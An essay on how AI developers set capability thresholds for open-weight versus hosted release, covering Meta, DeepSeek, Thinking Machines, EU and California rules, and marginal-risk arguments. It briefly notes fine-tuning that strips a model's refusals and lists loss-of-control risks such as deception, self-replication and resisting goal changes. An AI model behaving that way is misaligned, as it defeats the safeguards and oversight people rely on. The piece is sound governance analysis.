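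Meta was less sure about the next version's cybersecurity risk. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, it could not rule out that the model, before safeguards, was High in cybersecurity as well as in chemical and biological risks.

### Muse Glimmer

In August 2026, Meta released the first open-weight model in the series, the much smaller Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion parameters and learned from Muse Spark's outputs. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it Moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

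For chemistry and biology, Meta based the rating on tests. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on all six benchmarks in the card. It still scored 80.2% on ProtocolQA, slightly above the 79% that METR lists for human experts. A limit set at half the expert score would have kept Glimmer closed, but Meta considered it safe to publish.

Meta inferred Glimmer's rating for cybersecurity and loss of control from Muse Spark 1.0, which it had also rated Moderate or lower in those areas. But Meta had rated Muse Spark for a hosted product, and the framework requires cyber tests to include fine-tuned versions for open weights, but not for hosted products. Glimmer's rating may well be right because it is weaker than Muse Spark, but a hosted model's rating doesn't rule out everything an attacker could do with a smaller model's weights.

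### From Muse Spark 1.2 to Muse Spark Open

Meta also promised the weights of a larger model, a version of Muse Spark, which it planned to publish within weeks, according to eWeek's August article *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. On September 2, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 but wouldn't say whether it would publish that model's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

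On October 15, Meta released the weights of an older version of Muse Spark under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, which Meta had already hosted. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time.

In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta acknowledged that open weights raise their own concerns and said it had therefore given the model additional safety training. It reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it had measured and said the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. Meta called this framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a newer name than the one used in version 2.

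#### How could the model have passed?

Meta could not rule out a High rating for Muse Spark 1.1, so it isn't obvious how a later version of the model qualified for open release. If version 2 of the framework still applied in October, there are two main possibilities.

One possibility is that further tests showed the model to be Moderate or lower before any safeguards. "Could not rule out" is a cautious verdict that better evidence can overturn. But Muse Spark Open is based on a later version than 1.1, and Meta should have tested it more severely than a hosted model, including by fine-tuning it to bring out its most dangerous abilities.

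The other possibility is that the model was High and Meta judged its built-in safeguards sufficient. The additional safety training would then have to provide much of the protection that filters and monitoring provide for the hosted version. Relying on that training would be hard to justify unless it survived an attacker's attempts to undo it.

Retraining is also a realistic threat to this model. PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning it with supervised training and with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to remove gpt-oss's refusals. Meta encourages developers to adapt the model this way. Most who do will have ordinary reasons, but the same tools can weaken its refusals.

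Hardware costs give less protection than the model's size suggests. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. These computers are expensive, but a small company or a criminal group could buy them and run the model without renting from a cloud provider.

Meta doesn't say in its announcement whether the model passed because of its abilities or its safeguards. If the model was Moderate before safeguards, Meta used a lower capability threshold for publishing than for hosting. If it was High, Meta accepted safety training as a reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, and could later do the same for a stronger one.

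#### When should the evidence appear?

When Meta published the weights, it referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Under version 2, Meta commits to publishing a timely report on each frontier release and updating it promptly after a significant change, such as moving a model from closed deployment to open release.

This is one of the few places where version 2 treats opening a hosted model as a separate event. But Meta promises only to publish the report promptly, so it can come out after the weights. That delay is more tolerable for a hosted model than for an open release, which Meta can't reverse if outsiders find a mistake in the report. Requiring Meta to publish the full report a few weeks before the weights would let outsiders object while Meta could still change its decision.

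### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

Three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a stronger series that it kept closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the models as the company's most capable yet. Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding product, and the Full version is for subscribers to the coding product.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security reason fits a lower threshold for open release. The performance reason is harder to interpret and could be commercial, since a company earns less from selling access to its best model if competitors can offer the same one.

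In practice, Meta hosted its strongest model, Muse Wonder, and published a weaker one. Wang described a rule based on a model's rank among Meta's own models, rather than two capability thresholds. Under that rule, Meta could publish Muse Wonder once it releases a better model, whereas a capability threshold would still require Meta to show that the weights were safe to publish.

The two series may also differ more than ordinary test scores suggest. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in later training and on tasks it hadn't. Given its score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than Muse Spark's results would predict. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. People who download a model will use it for things its developer never tested, so a company planning to publish a model with a stronger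 base has reason to leave a larger safety margin.

### What the EU and California require

The main rules on frontier frameworks don't set a lower threshold for open weights either. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers both hosting and publication. Large developers choose their own thresholds, but they must describe them and their safeguards, and how they review them when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also describe how they secure unreleased weights, which implies that this duty ends when the weights are published.

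SB 53 is less clear about a hosted model that later becomes open. Developers have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If a company hosts a model for months and then publishes its weights unchanged, the model is arguably neither new nor substantially modified. Muse Spark Open had extra safety training, but it is debatable whether that counts as a substantial modification. Meta's promise in version 2 to update its report when it releases a closed model's weights covers this case more clearly than the law does.

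The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with how a model is released. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to make their safeguards robust against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, taking into account how they release and distribute the model. A signatory would struggle to justify publishing a dangerous model because it refuses harmful requests if a little retraining would remove those refusals. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so the Code doesn't determine how far apart the thresholds for open-weight release and hosted deployment should be.

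The Code also requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or delete them. Meta's own security rules make most sense if read the same way, though Meta isn't bound by the Code. Kitson notes that the company refused to sign it.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if their models pose systemic risk. Constantin observed, when Meta was still undecided about Muse Spark 1.3, that the exemption doesn't extend to frontier models. A company that publishes the weights of such a model must therefore still meet the Act's safety duties.

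## What do policies with separate rules for open weights require?

Meta uses the same risk levels for every kind of release, so it is stricter with open weights only in how it tests them and which safeguards it can count. DeepSeek goes further in the summary of its systemic risk policy, posted on December 3, 2026. The summary defines a capability level at which DeepSeek may host a model but may not publish the weights unless it can show a safety margin.

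In an earlier description of its training methods, DeepSeek wrote that it released all its model weights under the MIT licence. In the new summary, DeepSeek repeats its commitment to open weights but also sets out when it would withhold a model's weights.

It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from a Shanghai news site, reported that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website on December 4, and showed the company's transparency page on December 3 and 4. The article gives no reason for the removal, and ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the rules or may only be correcting the text. The December 3 version is still a detailed example of how a company that publishes its main models could write a lower open-release threshold.

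### Two channels and four risks

DeepSeek assesses open-weight release separately from service through its website and API. In both cases it looks at four risks:

- cyberattacks, especially on a large scale
- chemical and biological weapons, where a model could make any stage from design to use easier
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large groups or important decision-makers
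- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

The last category is broad and, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their open-weight framework, and Meta's framework doesn't list manipulation as a risk area.

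For each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A model's good tendencies are weaker evidence of safety for an open release than for a hosted one. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. But someone with the weights can train that inclination into the model. Good tendencies protect people who run the published version unchanged, but they don't limit what an attacker could turn it into.

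### What each level requires

DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed models available through an API. It then assigns the new model a level for each risk.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the usual safety assessment | Allowed after the usual safety assessment |
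| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Requires red-line analysis and strict safeguards | Also requires tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Requires red-line analysis; allowed if the remaining risk is acceptable | Not allowed unless the analysis shows a recorded safety margin; the committee must also approve |

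In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the risk that remains after safeguards with a limit the risk should not exceed. At L2, DeepSeek must also favour safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing the model in stages.

Published accounts differ on which models must be tested without guardrails. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists this testing as a condition for L2, while TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that every open-weight candidate must undergo it. The broader rule makes more sense because an L1 model also loses its server-side filters when its weights are published.

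To check whether a safeguard will keep working after release, DeepSeek would also have to attack it with further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. None of the published accounts mentions such a requirement.

L2 will probably matter more than L3 in DeepSeek's everyday decisions. Any model that would match or beat the best open-weight model on one of the four risks is at least L2, and DeepSeek competes to release such models. Its models may reach L3 much less often. The UK AI Security Institute found DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind leading closed models on cyber tasks, which would put it below L3 for cybersecurity.

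### Where does the frontier begin?

Safeguards on closed models make it hard to tell where L3 begins. Claude Fable 5 routes cyber requests to an older, weaker model, and SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. If DeepSeek tests its own model without filters and closed models with their filters on, it will underestimate the frontier, and its own model would reach L3 sooner, which errs on the side of caution.

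The choice of reference models can also make the rule looser. Claude Mythos 5 is far better at hacking than Fable 5 with its filters on, but only approved users have access to it. If DeepSeek included Mythos 5 in the frontier group, a new model could exceed every hacking tool available to the general public and still be classified as L2, so DeepSeek would not have to show a safety margin before publishing it.

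Both boundaries also move whenever another company releases a stronger model, a difficulty for any rule based on comparison.

### A model at L1 in biology and L3 in cybersecurity

DeepSeek grades each risk separately because a model can be ordinary overall and exceptionally dangerous in one area. The scores below are invented for a hypothetical DeepSeek model that is rated L1 for manipulation and loss of control.

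| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight model | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |
| Strongest closed model | 75 | 70 | 72.5 |
| New model | 52 | 72 | 62 |
| Level | L1 | L3 | L2, if DeepSeek used averages |

Under DeepSeek's rules, the model is L1 in biology and L3 in cybersecurity. Averaging the two levels would hide the problem, because the model's weakness in biology would offset its strength in hacking.

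To host the model, DeepSeek needs only the usual assessment for biology, but it has to carry out a red-line analysis for cybersecurity. In that analysis, it can consider filters, monitoring and account bans. If these reduce the risk of cyberattacks enough, DeepSeek can offer the hosted model to the public.

The low biology score doesn't help DeepSeek publish the weights, because anyone who downloads the model gets its hacking ability too. DeepSeek therefore has to follow the L3 rule, which requires it to test the model without server-side guardrails, show that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin, and get the committee's approval.

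If DeepSeek finds the risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If filtering the training data cut the cyber score by about a tenth, roughly the reduction Moonshot measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the score would fall from 72 to about 64, which is L2.

DeepSeek would still need a red-line analysis and committee approval, but the rule against publishing without a recorded margin would no longer apply. The model would still be nine points better at hacking than any model the public can download. A modest reduction in ability can therefore remove the policy's strictest requirement while leaving most of the danger, so the quality of the L2 analysis matters.

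### How the red lines treat deployment

DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Red lines in this framework mark unacceptable outcomes. The 2025 version also had yellow lines as early warnings.

Version 2.0 provides five red lines across DeepSeek's four risks. It defines each by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. Because deployment is part of the definition, a model's test score alone can't establish that it has crossed a red line.

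A model that can break into a company's network without human help might cross the red line only if its weights are public. If the developer offers it only to vetted security teams, the main threats are a dishonest employee and a thief with stolen credentials. If the developer publishes the weights, the threats include every criminal who can run the model.

This is the reasoning behind Anterola and colleagues' exposure scalar, without the numbers. An analyst using the red lines has to judge whether a given attacker could cause a given harm in a given setting. That avoids invented multipliers, but two analysts could reach different conclusions and have no figure to dispute.

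The red lines also correct a weakness in the three levels, which rate a model only against other models. A model could be the best in the world at persuasion and still be far from causing a catastrophe, so an L3 rating alone wouldn't justify withholding it. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models above L1, because it assumes that a model weaker than one already public is safe enough to publish.

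### How large is the safety margin?

DeepSeek gives no number for the margin it requires at L3. The hypothetical developer with the 100-point scale shows how much this matters. That developer accepts at most 16 units of risk. It can host models that score up to 80, but if users can remove the built-in safeguards, it can publish only models that score up to 50. Suppose the developer adopts DeepSeek's rule and treats 16 units as the red line.

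| Margin for open release | Highest risk allowed | Highest score for publication | Gap to hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 50 | 30 points |
| 1 unit | 15 | 49 | 31 points |
| A quarter of the limit | 12 | 46 | 34 points |
| Half the limit | 8 | 40 | 40 points |

Each of the last three rows would satisfy a rule that requires only a margin, even though one barely changes what the developer can publish and another widens the gap by one-third.

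The basic argument for two thresholds assumes that a developer accepts the same residual risk from hosting and publication. Any margin makes DeepSeek's rule stricter than that, since at L3 a published model must then have a lower residual risk than a hosted one. This is reasonable because publication is irreversible.

The policy requires DeepSeek to record the information it would need to choose a sensible margin. For each harm, DeepSeek has to assess the severity, the likelihood, and the uncertainty and its sources. It also has to estimate how much danger the release would add, both by itself and together with other releases. The combined estimate addresses Wallace and colleagues' worry that several open models could each add a little danger and together add a lot. DeepSeek could require a larger margin when it is more uncertain, but the policy sets no formula for this.

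Outsiders would see only part of DeepSeek's reasoning. 程 reports that the company would publish a model card with every general-purpose model it releases. The card would list the risks assessed, summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the decision. But DeepSeek would record the L3 margin internally, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis, so a reader could learn that DeepSeek had found a margin without learning its size.

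### Who decides?

DeepSeek needs approval from its AI ethics committee to openly release any L2 or L3 model. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Members come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts.

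ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek requires its safety evaluators to be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. This makes it harder for a release team to adjust the tests to suit its schedule. But the committee that decides on releases includes people from the model and product teams, who may have worked towards the release for months, and the policy gives no outsider a veto.

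DeepSeek could let an outside evaluator check the margin before an L3 release. It accepted similar outside scrutiny of V4 Pro when it commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI and gave up the right to revise the findings. But that assessment came out about three months after the weights, too late to affect the decision to publish them.

After release, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research on its open models and to receive complaints through a contact channel. It also expects its licence and terms of use to cover the four kinds of harm. The MIT licence doesn't cover them, so DeepSeek would have to add terms or choose another licence for its most dangerous open models.

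### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines also separates hosting from publication, but it sets no fixed levels. Its rule is to choose, at each step, "the most open option the evidence supports". The company starts by giving limited access to a model, then widens access as it learns more.

The company's evidence has to cover what harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It also has to cover whether other organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress.

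Thinking Machines describes several kinds of access that can come before publication:

- Defenders get early access through an API so that they can find and repair weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune the hosted model to build their own tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internal workings.
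- The public uses a monitored service, and the company looks for forms of misuse that could become more serious once the controls are gone.

A model doesn't have to pass through these in a fixed order, and it may never reach open weights. Under a fixed delay, by contrast, a developer eventually publishes every model.

Under this approach, the company in the earlier example, whose model is weak in biology and strong at hacking, might first give the model to software makers and hospitals' security suppliers, then open a filtered service to the public. It would publish the weights only if it had evidence that defenders could cope with attackers who had the model too. This approach is more demanding than DeepSeek's for L1 models. When Thinking Machines assessed Inkling, it didn't consider similarity to existing open-weight models enough reason to publish.

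The word "supports" is a weakness because it leaves unclear how much evidence is enough. Suppose a developer hosts a model for three months and finds no serious misuse. A cautious developer would ask for more evidence before publishing the weights, while a permissive one could treat those three months as sufficient.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled how to measure society's readiness or which changes should halt a wider release. It plans a more detailed framework with criteria for access and conditions for stopping. The company published its approach on July 31, 2026, just over two weeks after it released Inkling's weights, so outsiders can't tell from that release whether the company would hold back a model when the evidence was uncertain.

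### Other developers

Few other developers have written a separate rule for open weights. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as the first in China designed specifically for open-weight release of frontier models. If that is right, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax had no published equivalent when DeepSeek posted its policy.

Z.ai comes closest, since it helped produce Tse and colleagues' three-zone framework. The framework makes recommendations to developers in general, and it would restrict Z.ai's own releases only if the company committed to following it and said how it had graded each GLM model. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by running a two-week trial with vetted security partners, but that isn't evidence of a capability limit.

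Other Chinese companies treat open-weight models differently from closed ones in practice. Moonshot and Tencent limited how much they trained their models in cyberattacks before releasing the weights. Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed, but TechNode reported in early December that the company had released the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Alibaba's choice has the same immediate effect as a lower open-release threshold, but it could have a commercial motive, and nothing would stop the company from publishing its next flagship. A written threshold would let outsiders check whether a decision followed the rule. DeepSeek's version would only partly allow this, because its model cards would give reasons for a release but the company would keep the size of any L3 margin in its own records.

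## Does a comparable public model remove the need for a lower threshold?

DeepSeek's lowest level, L1, allows open release after only the usual safety assessment, provided people can already download a stronger model. This rests on the marginal-risk argument. If an equally capable model is already public, anyone who wants to misuse one can get it, so another release adds little danger and shouldn't be barred for its capability alone.

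Even if the argument is sound, it usually narrows the gap between the two thresholds without closing it. The hypothetical developer with the 100-point scale can host models that score up to 80 but publish only those up to 50 if users can strip out refusals. If another company publishes a model that scores 65, the developer could publish models up to 65 as well, which would cut the gap from 30 points to 15. The gap would disappear only once a public model scored 80. By then the developer's hosted safeguards would also protect people less, because an attacker blocked by them could download the other model.

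### From web search to rival models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone assessing an open model's danger should name the threat, describe the risks and defences that exist without the model, and then show what the model adds. A co-author wrote in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models* that this approach helps explain why the added risk is low in some cases where earlier digital technology already provides evidence.

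In a July 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly considered what risks open weights add to those of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government keep watching for signs of greater danger.

In 2024, a model's answers to biology questions were usually compared with a web search. Today the best alternative is often another open-weight model, so developers increasingly compare new models with existing ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates the two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

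Most of the leading open models now come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a US ban on open models would leave the Chinese ones in circulation, and that the US should develop safer ones instead. This is a good reason to doubt that a US ban would achieve much on its own, but it doesn't show that publishing a more capable American model would be harmless.

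### How developers use the argument

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, one of the most explicit, allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but was rewriting it by August.

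The last condition makes the clause more useful for hosting than for publication. Suppose a competitor has published a dangerous model whose only safeguard is trained refusals. OpenAI could remove some filters from a hosted model and still protect it better than the competitor protects its own. If OpenAI published a similar model, it would need a safeguard that withstands retraining better than refusals do.

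Meta's "net new" test differs from the marginal-risk argument because its baseline excludes general-purpose AI. Version 2 of Meta's framework covers a catastrophe only if people couldn't already cause it with existing tools and no access to general-purpose AI, so a rival's new model can't exclude a catastrophe from the framework. Meta's earlier framework was more open to the marginal-risk argument, because it rated a model Critical only if a threat scenario wouldn't occur without "this particular model". If a rival's model would have served the attackers equally well, Meta's model could have avoided that rating. Meta still tests comparable models, its own and other companies', but it uses the results mainly as context.

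For Inkling, Thinking Machines mainly asked how the model compared with existing open-weight models, but it did not treat that comparison as sufficient. DeepSeek gives the comparison more weight at L1, where it skips the red-line analysis.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The analogy fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. One airline's crashes don't endanger another's passengers, whereas an attacker refused by one AI company can use another's model.

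### How small steps add up

Suppose the strongest public model scores 50 on the hypothetical developer's scale and causes 16 units of harm a year, the most the developer accepts. Developers agree to treat a new model as comparable if it scores no more than 2 points above the best model available for download. Each new release becomes the reference for the next. Assume also, in the argument's favor, that weaker public models add no harm of their own.

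| Release | Score | Total harm per year | Harm added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 16 | – |
| 1st | 52 | 18.4 | 2.4 |
| 5th | 60 | 32 | 4.1 |
| 10th | 70 | 64 | 8.3 |
| 15th | 80 | 128 | 16.6 |

Each release follows the rule and raises harm by about 15%. After fifteen releases, harm is about eight times the original limit, and anyone can download a model as capable as the strongest one the developer may host behind all its safeguards.

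Koessler and colleagues recommend stating an increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If the developers in the example limited each release to an increase of 4 units, the fifth release would break the rule. But they could take smaller steps and still reach a score of 80 after about twice as many releases.

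*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about smaller steps and adds that the number of developers matters. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. If they continue for a year, with each step building on the last, the risk more than triples.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company weakens its protections and others quickly follow. In a "boiling frog" process, many companies make small, defensible decisions and nobody notices their combined effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues address open weights specifically, and reject as a "slippery slope" any policy that makes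 a release depend on comparison with earlier open releases.

### What a fixed reference changes

A developer could compare each model with a fixed reference, such as the harm people would do without AI. Anterola and colleagues calculate added harm this way, and they note that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. In the example, the first release raises the total to 18.4 units, so a fixed limit of 16 would block even that release.

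A fixed limit can also block releases that add no harm. Once another company has published a model that scores 65, harm is about 45 units even if the hypothetical developer publishes nothing. Under the example's assumptions, a second model that scores 65 adds no harm, so withholding it only gives up any benefits. Cumulative risk is therefore a strong reason not to publish a more capable model, but a weak reason to withhold one that really is no more dangerous.

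A policy can account for both problems. While total harm is below the limit, developers could publish models that add a little harm. Once the total exceeds the limit, they could publish only models that don't raise it further. DeepSeek's L1 resembles the second part because it covers only models weaker than the strongest public one. But that reference point rises whenever any company publishes a more dangerous model, so more of DeepSeek's future models then qualify for L1.

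Measurement error can also push the reference upwards. If a test has a standard error of 3 points, a model that is truly 3 points more capable than the reference has about a 16% chance of scoring no higher. If the developer then publishes it, everyone gets a more dangerous model, and the developer can't take it back. The opposite error only delays a harmless release, and the developer can correct it by publishing the model later. Mistaken releases therefore accumulate, and a safety margin would make them rarer.

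Companies can weaken the rule further by counting models that don't exist yet. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company takes into account the risk it expects from its competitors, all of them may behave recklessly because each expects the others to. For example, two developers could each publish a model because they expect the other to publish one soon. Even if a developer is right that its competitor will publish, publishing six months earlier adds six months of harm.

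Someone would also have to track the combined risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer can do the first two on its own, but it can't reduce the risk from models that other companies have already published.

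### How far behind are open models?

Whether a comparable public model exists depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability. To get this figure, AISI tested an open model, found the closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

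AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest suited a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

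The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. On the 32-step corporate attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading cyber model even when it came out. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

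In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap may have been slightly narrower than AISI's figures suggest, at least in 2026 and perhaps in both periods, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, and AISI doesn't treat it as a forecast. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large gains in April 2026, and the July results couldn't show how soon open models would match them.

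Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 later that July. AISI and CAISI found that it was better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In one test, which used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 could not manage the most difficult levels of exploitation.

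If the lag stays in this range, the marginal-risk argument can support publishing a model that its developer has hosted for most of a year. It offers much less support for publishing a new frontier model, because nobody can yet download an equivalent.

### What counts as comparable?

Two models with the same test score can differ in how much harm they would do, most clearly when one is hosted and the other is downloadable. An attacker who can't get past a hosted model's filters can't use it as a substitute for a downloadable model, so a developer that wants to publish weights should compare its model with others whose weights are public.

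Price can matter as much as ability. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, $1,000 pays for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with V4 Pro. For harms that grow with the number of attempts, such as fraud or searching code for flaws, a cheaper model can add a lot of danger without scoring any higher. (AISI used advertised prices, so actual costs may differ.)

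Hardware has a similar effect. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3, while the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a developer fitted Kimi K3's abilities into a model that ran on one GPU, the new model would score no higher than Kimi K3 on tests. Yet releasing it would give those abilities to many people who could download Kimi K3 but not run it.

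Customisation and ease of use can be hard to measure with a score, so Thinking Machines had good reason to consider them separately for Inkling. Another model could match existing ones on every test and still be much easier to adapt for harm.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold before a company can weaken its protections without increasing misuse:

- Attackers know about the other model. Some may use a famous model even when a more dangerous one is available.
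- They can switch to it easily. Moving from a hosted service to a downloaded model takes effort.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

The argument is weaker still for harm that nobody intends. If one model gives bad medical advice, a second with the same fault harms additional people, and the first does nothing to reduce that harm. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about loss of control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

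A new release can also draw people away from a more dangerous model. Hedlin hopes that people would choose safer American open models over less protected Chinese ones. Ordinary users might well switch, which would reduce accidents, but someone who chose a model because it rarely refuses has no reason to switch.

Companies often can't tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work, and Williams and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle. The obstacle is smaller for open-weight models, because a developer can download the other model and run the same tests on it. The comparison is fair only if testers modify both models equally, which OpenAI didn't do for gpt-oss.

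### Whom does withholding delay?

A substitute may be available to some people but not others. Commey builds a mathematical model on this assumption, dividing the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get, so there are more of them when access is easier. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and include the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

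Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In his baseline, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 1.43 (λ = 0.70). He also assumes that each group searches independently and that a substitute is either good enough or useless.

His first result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. He measures each group's time as λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the rate at which he discounts future years. With his baseline ρ of 0.35, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years and defenders 1.90, so the attackers' advantage is small.

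The second result is how much an immediate release adds to what a group can be expected to have after t years. The chance that the group still has no substitute by then is e^(−λt), so if the model's usefulness to the group is q, the release adds q × e^(−λt). The table shows this amount after one year, with q equal to 1 except where stated.

| Case | Attackers' λ | Defenders' λ | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
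|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model is five times as useful to attackers | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Withholding the model delays defenders more in the first case and attackers more in the second. In the third, attackers find substitutes faster, but the model is so useful to them that release still helps them more than it helps defenders. The table leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other source and so get nearly the full value of a release. A developer that says "the serious attackers already have this" is overlooking the group that release helps most.

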